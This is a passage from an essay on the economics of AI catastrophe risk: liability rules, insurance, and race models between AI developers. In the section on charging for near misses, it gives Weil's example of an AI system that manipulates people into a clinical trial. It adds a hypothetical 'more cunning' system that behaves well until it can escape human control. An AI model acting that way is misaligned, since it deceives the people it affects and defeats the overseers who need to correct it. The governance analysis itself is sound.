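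Companies sometimes admit to this problem. Askell and colleagues recount that Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition, which governments or businesses could use to invade privacy or suppress political speech. Safeguards against such misuse cost money that a company may never earn back if nobody can hold it liable. Companies that use AI can also push risk onto others. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking the work of AI agents is becoming much more expensive than producing it. A company that uses unchecked agents keeps the gains, while the hidden errors build up across the economy.

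### Would developers who could die count the loss?

Matthew Barnett objected on the EA Forum that an AI that threatens human existence also threatens its developers. To test this objection, suppose a company head has a fortune of $10 billion and values her own life at another $10 billion, so extinction would cost her $20 billion by her own reckoning. If every other life is valued at $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use, the world's 8 billion other people would lose $8,000 trillion. The company head would bear about one part in 400,000 of the total.

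That fraction does not determine how much risk she will take, because she compares her own loss with her own gain. If a faster launch would bring earlier medicines and higher incomes worth 3% of the value of each person's life, including hers, she would accept a risk of extinction of up to 3%, and so would anyone else who thought only of themselves. Her share of the gains is as tiny as her share of the losses, so the two cancel. Barnett is right at least that someone who will die with everybody else has as much selfish reason for caution as any member of the public.

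Now suppose the faster launch also earns her $2 billion, a tenth of what she stands to lose. She will accept a risk of up to 13%, although the limit for everyone else is still 3%. At a risk of 10%, her expected gain is $600 million, while the rest of the world's expected loss is $560 trillion. A prize won from rivals would widen the gap further.

Counting future people widens the gap too. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent a trillion births. Those people would gain almost nothing from AI arriving a few years sooner, so including them adds to the losses but hardly to the benefits.

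| Whose gains and losses count | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| The company head, including her $2 billion | 13% |
| Everyone alive today | 3% |
| Everyone alive, and future people at 1% of the weight | 1.3% |
| Everyone alive, and future people at full weight | 0.02% |

Some philosophers think it is no loss to anyone if a person never comes to exist. On that view, the second row is the right standard, and the company head still accepts more than four times the acceptable risk.

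Barnett's case becomes stronger if the gambler cares about strangers at all. At a 10% risk, other people's net expected loss is equivalent to 560 million deaths. If she would pay $1.07 to save one stranger's life, and valued all those lives at the same rate, her $600 million gain would disappear. Almost anyone would pay that much to save one life. But people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number in danger, and someone who would give $1,000 to save one child won't give a million times as much to save a million. External costs can therefore explain a reckless gamble with extinction only if the gambler doesn't value every life at the rate she would pay to save one. Otherwise, she more likely doesn't believe the 10% figure or expects a rival to run the risk anyway.

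### Disasters that the developer survives

Barnett's objection is much weaker for disasters that most people survive. Suppose an AI system causes one million deaths. That is far short of a catastrophe as defined here, but at $1 million a life the harm is $1 trillion. If the victims are a random sample of humanity, the company head has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being among them, which she counts as a $2.5 million loss. She would still expect to gain from her $2 billion launch even if the disaster were certain, unless lost customers, lawsuits or prison outweighed the gain.

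She could also survive a larger disaster. If civilisation collapsed and half the world's people died, a billionaire with a guarded house and her own food and power supply might put her own chance of dying at 10%. She would then see the danger to herself as a fifth of the average person's, and her share of the losses would no longer match her share of the gains. Barnett was writing about threats to human existence, so this example doesn't refute the objection, but it shows that the objection doesn't apply to every catastrophe.

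Fear for their own lives therefore restrains developers least in disasters after which courts still function, and in those cases the law can make them pay damages.

### Strict liability

Under *strict liability*, whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. The more common rule in accident law is *negligence*, under which they pay only if a court finds they took too little care.

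Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains the economics of the two rules. A company spends x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of spending is the one that minimises

x + p(x)·h,

the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the company pays both, so it chooses the best level in its own interest. The court only has to measure the harm and doesn't need to know which precautions were worthwhile.

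Negligence leads to the same level of care if the court sets its standard correctly, because meeting the standard exactly is cheapest for the company. But some accidents happen despite good care, and a careful company pays nothing for them, so it has no reason to count them when it decides whether, or how often, to engage in a dangerous activity. Shavell adds that the same problem arises with any conduct that courts find hard to judge, such as research and development.

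This gap matters for AI because training a very capable system may be dangerous however carefully the developer does it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay from the 2024 debate over AI regulation in California, Weil, a law professor, gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects that courts would likewise check whether an AI developer had run the standard safety tests, but not whether it was reasonable to train a system that nobody understood. American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, and Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI as one of them.

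Strict liability could also slow AI down too much. Weil replies that if a system does more good than harm, its developer and customers will be willing to cover the cost through higher prices. That is true when the people who benefit are the ones who pay, but if much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product, the developer pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit. Under the earlier formula for a single developer, a company that captures a quarter of the benefits and pays for all the harm accepts a risk of 0.25% when the best level is 1%. Barnett's proviso about external benefits covers this problem, and it applies most strongly to the medical discoveries that developers cite as their reason for hurrying.

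### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A court cannot collect more than a company has. Economists call a person or company "judgment proof" if it could not pay in full for the harm it might do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows how this weakens liability. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost him $100,000 in damages like one that would cost $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that should not be built, because the plant could do billions of dollars of damage but the company can lose at most $100 million. For the same reason, the company has too little incentive to spend money on safety once the plant is running.

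The company now minimises x + p(x)·y, where its assets, y, have replaced the true harm, h. Suppose the risk of the $1 trillion disaster halves whenever a developer doubles its safety spending, from 2% at $5 billion to 1% at $10 billion. The best level of spending for society is then $10 billion. The table shows what developers with different assets would do under each rule if courts set the negligence standard at that level.

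| Developer's assets | Safety spending and risk under strict liability | Safety spending and risk under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $2.2 billion, 4.5% | $2.2 billion, 4.5% |
| $300 billion | $5.5 billion, 1.8% | $10 billion, 1% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion, 1% | $10 billion, 1% |

The poorest developer spends, under either rule, less than a quarter of what it should on care. The middle developer is more careful under negligence than under strict liability. If it ignored the court's standard, it would spend $5.5 billion on care and expect to pay another $5.5 billion in damages, so meeting the standard for $10 billion is cheaper. Shavell proves this result in general. Good care removes the whole liability under negligence, but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability.

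This is a problem for Weil's argument, because strict liability can produce less safety spending than negligence when a company could pay for much of the harm but not all of it. However, negligence has this advantage only if the court knows that $10 billion is the right amount, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for frontier AI. Weil quotes a letter in which Anthropic called AI safety "a nascent field" whose best practices are still a matter for research.

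Trout reports strong evidence, from studies of industries that damage the environment, that companies respond to the limit on what they can lose. He also reports a partial exception. If a ruinous accident happened, a company would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions cost it less than they seem to. This effect is small when the accident is unlikely, so it helps little with catastrophes.

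The largest AI companies have far more to lose than the electricity company in Shavell's example. But much of their value depends on what investors expect them to earn, and a disaster caused by their own system could destroy that value before victims collected compensation.

### Charging for near misses

After a sufficiently large disaster there would be no working court, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in these cases. He proposes making developers pay earlier, when their systems cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. On top of compensating the victims, they would pay *punitive damages* to reflect the uninsurable risk they had taken.

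Weil imagines a drug company using an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted it to deceive anyone. A more cunning system with the same flaw might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Compensating the injured participants would cover only the harm that occurred, so Weil would add a charge for the risk of the much larger harm.

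Weil's reasoning extends Shavell's older principle for injurers who sometimes escape liability. If a polluter has a one in four chance of being held liable, Shavell's formula multiplies the damages by four, so that on average the polluter pays for all the harm it does. No multiplier works for extinction, because the chance of paying afterwards is zero. Weil would therefore attach the charge to a different event that comes from the same danger but leaves a court able to collect.

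Whether this is enough depends on how often near misses happen. If they are 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, the threat of paying a given sum after a near miss deters a developer as much as the threat of paying 1,000 times that sum after the catastrophe. Weil therefore estimates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, he thinks they would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks. Even at the 1,000-to-1 ratio, a developer that could pay at most $50 billion would count only $50 trillion of harm, about 0.6% of the $8,000 trillion loss in the extinction example. That is still much more than the one part in 400,000 that the company head counted on her own account.

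A developer could also make near misses rarer without making the catastrophe less likely, for instance by training out the clumsy deceptions that people notice. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability would give companies strong incentives to do this. He would make punitive damages larger the more that preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Judges and juries would have to estimate that effect, as well as the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

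The U.S. Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the participants in Weil's clinical trial received $10 million, the punitive damages would ordinarily have to stay below $100 million, however large the danger. His proposal would probably need either a statute or a court willing to accept that the risk to everyone else justifies a higher ratio.

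Weil lists cases that liability could not reach. If a developer publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and a leading company responds by rushing out a dangerous system, nobody could plausibly sue the first developer. Companies might move to countries with weaker laws. Governments are usually immune from lawsuits, and their officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss, so the threat of damages would do little to restrain a state that builds its own AI.

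### When is regulation better than liability?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued for it, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation for frontier AI because developers know their own systems better than any official does. Weil thinks no rules a regulator could write would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above a certain capability level. Liability is also cheaper to run, since courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors must work all the time. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

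Regulation has an advantage over liability when a developer couldn't pay for the harm it causes or might not be sued, and both problems become more serious as the possible harm grows. If a company's chatbot gives a customer bad tax advice, the company can easily pay for the harm and the customer will know whom to sue. After a catastrophe, the developer could not pay, and there might be no one left to make it pay. A regulator can act beforehand, and a tax on expected harm, like the one Barnett would favour if external costs were large, doesn't require the developer to own enough to cover the actual harm.

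The companion paper *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack information, and liability is weaker when a company might escape a lawsuit or run out of money, so each can make up for some of the other's failings. Under regulation alone, a company that obeys every safety rule pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it may do too much of the dangerous activity.

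Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should lead AI governance. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. Judged by Shavell's conditions, Weil's case is stronger than his critics' for harms that a company could pay for and weaker for catastrophes, but the same AI system may be capable of causing both.

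### Compulsory insurance

A developer that must buy insurance for the full harm it could cause pays for the risk every year, whether or not a disaster happens. In the example with the $1 trillion disaster, spending $2.2 billion on safety leaves a 4.5% risk, so a fair premium would be about $45 billion. If the developer spends $10 billion on safety, the premium falls to $10 billion. Even the developer with only $50 billion will now choose the best level of safety, and it will abandon the project if it values it at less than the $20 billion total for safety and insurance. The insurer's estimate of the risk also replaces the developer's own, which helps when the developer is over-confident.

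All this depends on the insurer being able to observe how careful the developer is. In his 1986 paper, Shavell considers an electricity company with $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer can't observe the company's care and charges everyone the same, better staff training won't lower the premium, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it. Without insurance, it would at least have had its own $200 million at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that such requirements can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate but have few assets. In AI, that would protect the largest developers from competition.

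Insurers' record as private regulators is mixed. Trout collects cases where they enforced safety codes, audited companies and paid for research. The main American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. In other cases, insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or helped companies avoid liability by ticking boxes. He proposes two tests for when insurance will do more good than harm. There must be a problem for the insurer to correct, such as a company that cannot pay for the damage it might do or a founder who is too optimistic, and the insurer must be able to correct it by watching its customers closely and adjusting its prices. In his analysis, insurance can help most where accidents are rare and very large and the victims are strangers.

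Trout concludes that frontier AI passes the first test but will not pass the second without government intervention. He recommends that the law require the few leading developers to insure against the large disasters that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. He would forbid a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would again be trusting its own estimate. He thinks a broad requirement that covered routine harms would work less well. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and his conclusion would create business for his industry, though he says the company did not fund the research. Weil also favours compulsory insurance. The requirements in his plan would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the notice for a talk he gave in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

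Trout's case studies of how insurers price catastrophic risks include cyberattacks, pandemics, terrorism and nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance for their own sites. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator must contribute, up to a legal limit. This arrangement resembles Trout's jointly owned insurer, and it gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. An AI developer with a similar obligation would lose money from a rival's disaster even if its own systems were safe.

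Weil doesn't think the nuclear model suits AI. A cap on liability makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but it removes the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Regulators also know how to make a reactor safe, but they don't yet know how to do that for advanced AI. He adds that the liability scheme and strict safety rules together almost entirely stifled nuclear power, even though it has proved much safer than coal or gas. So the nuclear example also shows that a society can lose a lot by being too cautious about a useful technology.

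Insurers face two further problems with AI. First, they have no history of AI disasters from which to calculate a price. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, add that the systems are opaque and that many industries rely on the same few models, so a single fault could lead to claims from all of them at once. Second, insurers can run out of money. An insurer with $100 billion has no more reason to worry about a loss of $8,000 trillion than about a loss of $100 billion. Trout counts any large, sudden accident costing over $100 million as catastrophic, but that threshold is a tiny fraction of the losses at issue here. Insurance makes developers count larger disasters than they otherwise would, but not disasters close to the scale of extinction.

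### The law in late 2026

Weil's 2024 essay described negligence as the only clear way to sue an AI developer under general American law. Since then, no American statute appears to have made frontier developers strictly liable for a catastrophe or required them to insure against one. California came closest to a stronger law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required large developers to undergo yearly outside audits and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. Anthropic had objected to an earlier version, arguing that the state should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing rules beforehand.

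A milder California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require outside audits, and a fine of that size means little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The European Union relies more on regulation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, and it lets the European Commission fine those that do not. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. A revised product liability directive does cover software that goes on sale from 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove the producer was negligent, but they will generally have to show that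 the product was defective. Unless a member country decides otherwise, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, even though undiscovered dangers are Weil's main reason for holding careful developers liable.

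## Why might rivals who know and share the danger still race, and what could stop them?

Competition can make hurrying the better choice for each of two developers, even if both know how dangerous AI is and a catastrophe would kill the people who run them along with everyone else. Both would be better off if neither hurried.

### A two-developer game

Two developers each choose either to be careful or to race. Each values its own survival at 100, and the winner also gets a prize worth 100. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a developer that races against a careful rival wins 90% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, and each developer that races adds r percentage points.

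Suppose r is 10. If both developers are careful, they have a 98% chance of survival and each expects half the prize, which gives each 0.98 × 150 = 147. If only one races, the chance of survival falls to 88%. The racer then expects 0.88 × 190 = 167.2 and its rival 0.88 × 110 = 96.8. If both race, the chance of survival falls to 78% and each expects 0.78 × 150 = 117.

| Developer's own choice | Its payoff if the rival is careful | Its payoff if the rival races |
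|---|---|---|
| Careful | 147 | 96.8 |
| Race | 167.2 | 117 |

Each developer gains 20.2 by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, and each expects 117 instead of the 147 it could expect if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers know the odds and fully count their own deaths, but each ignores the harm it does to the other. A developer that starts to race gains 20.2 and lowers its careful rival's expected payoff by 50.2. That harm is an external cost, even though it falls on another developer in the race. The game leaves out harm to bystanders, which would make racing look even worse.

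With r as a fraction, the gain from racing is 39.2 − 190r, which falls as r rises and reaches zero at about 20.6 points. Above that level, each developer does best by taking care whatever the rival does, so the race ends without any need for an agreement. Just below it, at r = 20, the developers still race, knowingly accepting a 42% chance of catastrophe.

Evidence alone would therefore end this race only if it moved both developers' estimates of r across the threshold. Developers who believed that r was 10 would stop on learning that it was 30, but developers who believed it was 2 would carry on after learning that it was 15, even though their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have risen from 6% to 32%. If the evidence convinces only one developer that r is 30, that developer becomes careful and the other races alone, which cuts the risk from 62% to 32%.

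The line also depends on the prize. If the prize is worth P, racing stops paying when

r = 0.392P / (100 + 0.9P).

With a prize of 33 the line is at 10 points, so cutting the prize by two thirds would stop the original race without changing anyone's beliefs. The line never rises above about 44 points, however large the prize is, so in this game strong enough evidence would always stop rational developers.

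### When one developer's caution cannot lower the risk

That last conclusion assumes that each developer that races adds to the danger. In the game, a developer that stays careful while its rival races lowers the risk from 22% to 12%. Suppose instead that the danger depends only on how advanced the leading system is, so a second racer adds no danger. If r is 30, the payoffs change as follows.

| Developer's own choice | Its payoff if the rival is careful | Its payoff if the rival races |
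|---|---|---|
| Careful | 147 | 74.8 |
| Race | 129.2 | 102 |

Each developer now wants to be careful if its rival is careful, and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both race, and the result depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, a developer should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that its rival will be careful too. At r = 50, a 26% chance is enough. Evidence of danger cannot end this race by itself, because a developer that is sure its rival will race should race too, however dangerous AI is. But developers need less trust in each other to be careful when AI is known to be more dangerous.

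Tan's result that a shared catastrophe drops out of the comparison comes from the same assumption. In Tan's model, the developer that deploys first pays an investment I and gains an AI system worth V if it turns out to be safe, which has probability π. In a winner-takes-all race, the follower gains nothing. If the system is unsafe, both developers lose D. The leader expects πV − (1−π)D − I and the follower expects −(1−π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both, so each developer wants to go first whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

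Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and is worth 40 if safe, while a disaster would cost each developer 500. The leader expects −24 from deploying, which is worse than the zero it would get if nobody deployed but better than the −50 it would expect as the follower. Tan calls the range of system values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from about 11 to about 67. If the disaster would cost each developer 1,000, the region extends to about 122, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

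The follower's payoff includes the whole disaster term because Tan assumes that the rival deploys at that moment anyway, with the same chance of failure, so waiting makes the follower no safer. This may describe a developer that is certain its rival is about to launch. But if the rival would also wait, waiting avoids the danger and D matters again. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide before the race is under way. Mutual restraint can be stable there if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He also contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where the side that holds its fire survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter. His result shows the danger of believing that a rival cannot be stopped, but it does not show that the belief is true.

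### Is racing in a developer's own interest?

Katja Grace argues that hurrying is a mistake, even on selfish grounds, if the prize is imaginary, and the two-developer game can quantify her point. At r = 10, racing is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 33. A developer that thinks the winner has only a one in four chance of controlling and profiting from what it has built should value the prize at 25. It should then be careful out of self-interest, even if its rival races and they have no agreement.

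Grace's argument is strongest when a developer's own haste adds to the danger. If a rival will certainly create the same danger, even a small prize is a reason to race, as in the coordination game. So people who agree with her about the prize may still disagree with her about racing, because they have different views on whether one developer's restraint makes anyone safer.

Developers can also race for a prize that is not worth the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area. When the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected payoff for them, while below that size the expected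 payoff is positive. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

### What happens when rivals can see each other's progress?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which knowing rivals' capabilities can add danger. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building an AI that works and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. At e = 1, a rival's success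 is as bad as a disaster.

The table uses their formulas for teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, which means that skill can help a team up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| What the teams know | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

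When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, they all choose the same level of safety, and each weighs a small gain in its chance of winning against the extra risk of disaster if it wins. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions, but the winner is usually strong. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on how far ahead it is of the second team. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take fewer precautions and overtake it.

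Armstrong and his co-authors find an exception when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with cutting corners. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. The researchers suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, common aims or mergers, and note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

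Their teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. In models where developers can observe and react to each other, openness can help them stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Progress increases a developer's profits and reduces its rival's, but pushing the most advanced system further risks a disaster that ends both developers' profits. At first the gain from progress exceeds the added risk, so each developer continues whatever its rival does. Past a certain point, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

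If each developer can instantly see whether the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point where its own profits no longer justify the risk. Either one can stop there, knowing that the other will see it and have no reason to go on alone. Competition still has a drawback, because the developers always go at least as far as a monopolist would. They may also stop much later than the public would choose.

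Slow detection weakens this restraint. If developers take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain in the model. With quicker detection they do stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they go too far. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average detection delay.

A developer may also race because it suspects that its rival will never stop. In the version of the model where both developers would prefer to stop from the beginning, too little trust always leads to a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, racing forever and stopping immediately are both stable outcomes. With high trust, two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help at moderate levels of trust, because a developer then loses less by waiting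 to see whether its rival stops first. Some extra transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models developers who can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the most advanced system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a developer's profits by 4%, a month of its rival's progress cuts them by 2%, and safety advances at half the full speed of development. Suppose also that getting ahead of safety carries a constant monthly risk of disaster. If that risk is below 1%, the developers race, and permanent restraint isn't stable. Between 1% and 2%, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable. Above 2%, keeping pace is still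 stable but unrestrained racing is not. Faster safety research and more patient developers make restraint easier to sustain.

In the middle range, the threat that a rival will respond by racing can deter each developer from racing first. Secrecy weakens this threat. If rivals see a new system only six months after it was built, a developer that cheats gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before anyone reacts. Restraint can survive a much longer lag when the danger is greater. With the same numbers, and investors who discount future profits by 3% a month, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 5 months if the risk is 1.1% a month and about 31 months if it is 1.5%. Outside evaluators who work inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on systems the public has not yet seen.

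### How much of the excess speed comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two of the forces that make competing developers move too fast. Each developer counts only its own share of the extra danger it creates for the whole industry, and each hopes to win a prize from its rivals. Gan models three developers deciding how much of their computing power to use for making their systems more capable, in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

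When the developers race, each spends half its computing power on this research. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the developers' combined payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, stretch the period to 69 months and lower the risk to about 6%. This calculation leaves out losses to people outside the industry, so a rule designed for the public could be stricter.

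Removing the forces one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| What Gan removes first | Risk while racing | Risk after the first removal | Risk under a common rule | Share of the gap that the prize explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize for speed | 75% | 12% | 6% | 91% |
| The uncounted danger to rivals | 75% | 33% | 6% | 39% |

The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply, as the three fractions did in the single-developer example. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates needs only a third of the reward to justify the same speed, which makes the prize three times as powerful.

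These figures come from scenarios and are not estimates of how real companies behave. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the prize explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is 44%, so by that measure the uncounted danger matters more than the prize.

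Gan also has no independent measure of how strongly the prize rewards speed. He assumes that developers spend half their computing power on research, then calculates how strong the reward must be to make them do so. Impatience and uncounted danger account for a small part of that speed, and the model attributes the rest to the prize. But wrong beliefs or high risk tolerance, which the model leaves out, could also explain the rest. By Gan's formulas, developers who believed the risk was about 12% when it was really 75% would race just as fast with no prize at all. The speed of a race alone is therefore not enough to tell whether developers are racing for the prize or underestimating the danger.

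In Gan's model, as in the others, more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. In his main scenario the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed, and that mergers can sometimes improve welfare. Armstrong and colleagues find one exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team that cut corners is then less likely to win.

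### Why does one developer's restraint achieve less than a common rule?

In Gan's model, if one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule while the other two remain free to choose, those two slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The other two are still building dangerous systems, and each can still take the prize from the other. If the prize is small compared with what developers would keep anyway, modest restraint by one makes the others go slightly faster.

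In the two-developer game with a race at r = 10, a developer that becomes careful on its own lowers the risk from 22% to 12%, but its payoff falls from 117 to 96.8. If only the most advanced system matters, it loses a similar amount and doesn't reduce the risk at all. A rule that applies to every developer protects each from this loss because no rival can take advantage of its caution.

A rule on safety spending alone does much less than a rule on speed. Gan models a rule that makes every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%. The developers respond by racing harder and putting all their remaining computing power into making systems more capable. The risk is still 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits their speed. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers safety controls but not speed, so in the model developers would still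 have the same reason to hurry.

Even if the common rule may delay the end of the period by no more than a year, the best such rule cuts the risk from 75% to 47%. Developers could also share discoveries instead of limiting them. If they all published their findings on AI capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the coordinated pace without any limit. Gan notes that real publication comes with delays and that companies keep some research private. Publication would also give findings to foreign rivals. In Gan's ideal case no developer has a lead, whereas in the 2013 model rivals only learn from public information how large the lead is.

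### Agreements that developers would keep

Developers that agree on a common rule may still break it. At r = 10 in the two-developer game, a developer that breaks an agreement to be careful gains 20.2 if its rival suspects nothing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. But Amodei said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, according to the account that Fudenberg and Koh quote.

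An agreement becomes binding when a developer would lose more than it gains by breaking it. A penalty can ensure this. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty in the game must be greater than about 40, or four tenths of the value a developer places on its own survival. Retaliation can also work. If the rival discovers the cheating early enough to race as well, the cheat gets 117 instead of 167.2, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the rival has better than a 40% chance of finding out in time. Retaliation can work between states, which have no court above them, provided that each can see what the other is doing.

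Tan proposes making each developer deposit a large sum with an independent custodian. A developer would lose the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The penalty falls before any disaster, so it doesn't depend on courts surviving a catastrophe. But in his model, the deposit needed to remove the whole incentive to race is twice what the disaster would cost each player, which no company or government could pay. He therefore thinks partial deposits would mainly help with disasters that society would survive.

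His other remedy is sharing the prize. In the numerical example with a disaster costing 500, developers would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both if the loser received about 45% of the prize. An even split would remove any advantage from being first. In the two-developer game at r = 10, guaranteeing the loser about 29% of the prize is enough to end the race. The promise to share has to be credible, since a winner with a decisive advantage might not pay.

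Verifying that everyone is keeping to an agreement requires something inspectors can measure. Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware, requiring independent safety audits, and requiring developers to be able to explain how their systems work. Monitoring hardware can show how much computing power a developer has, but it is harder to tell whether particular chips are serving customers or doing research.

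Gan's formulas suggest that a stricter limit can be harder to police. Under the rule that allows only 0.06% of computing power for research, a developer that secretly used one more percentage point would finish about 24 months early, raising its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 75%. Under the gentler rule that allows a one-year delay, each developer may spend 7.7% on research. One extra point would then bring the cheat's finish forward by less than a month and raise its chance of winning only to about 35%. An enforceable limit may therefore reduce the danger more than a stricter one that inspectors can't enforce.

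Even perfect monitoring could fail near the end of a race. Tan argues that reliable monitoring calms a race while no developer is close to success, since each can see that it has time. But once a lagging developer learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may launch an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid losing everything. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

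A common rule between companies also raises a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Gan argues that the law should treat safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Exempting safety agreements could still do harm, because a rule that holds back everyone equally also protects whoever is already in the lead.

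### Could rival states agree to stop?

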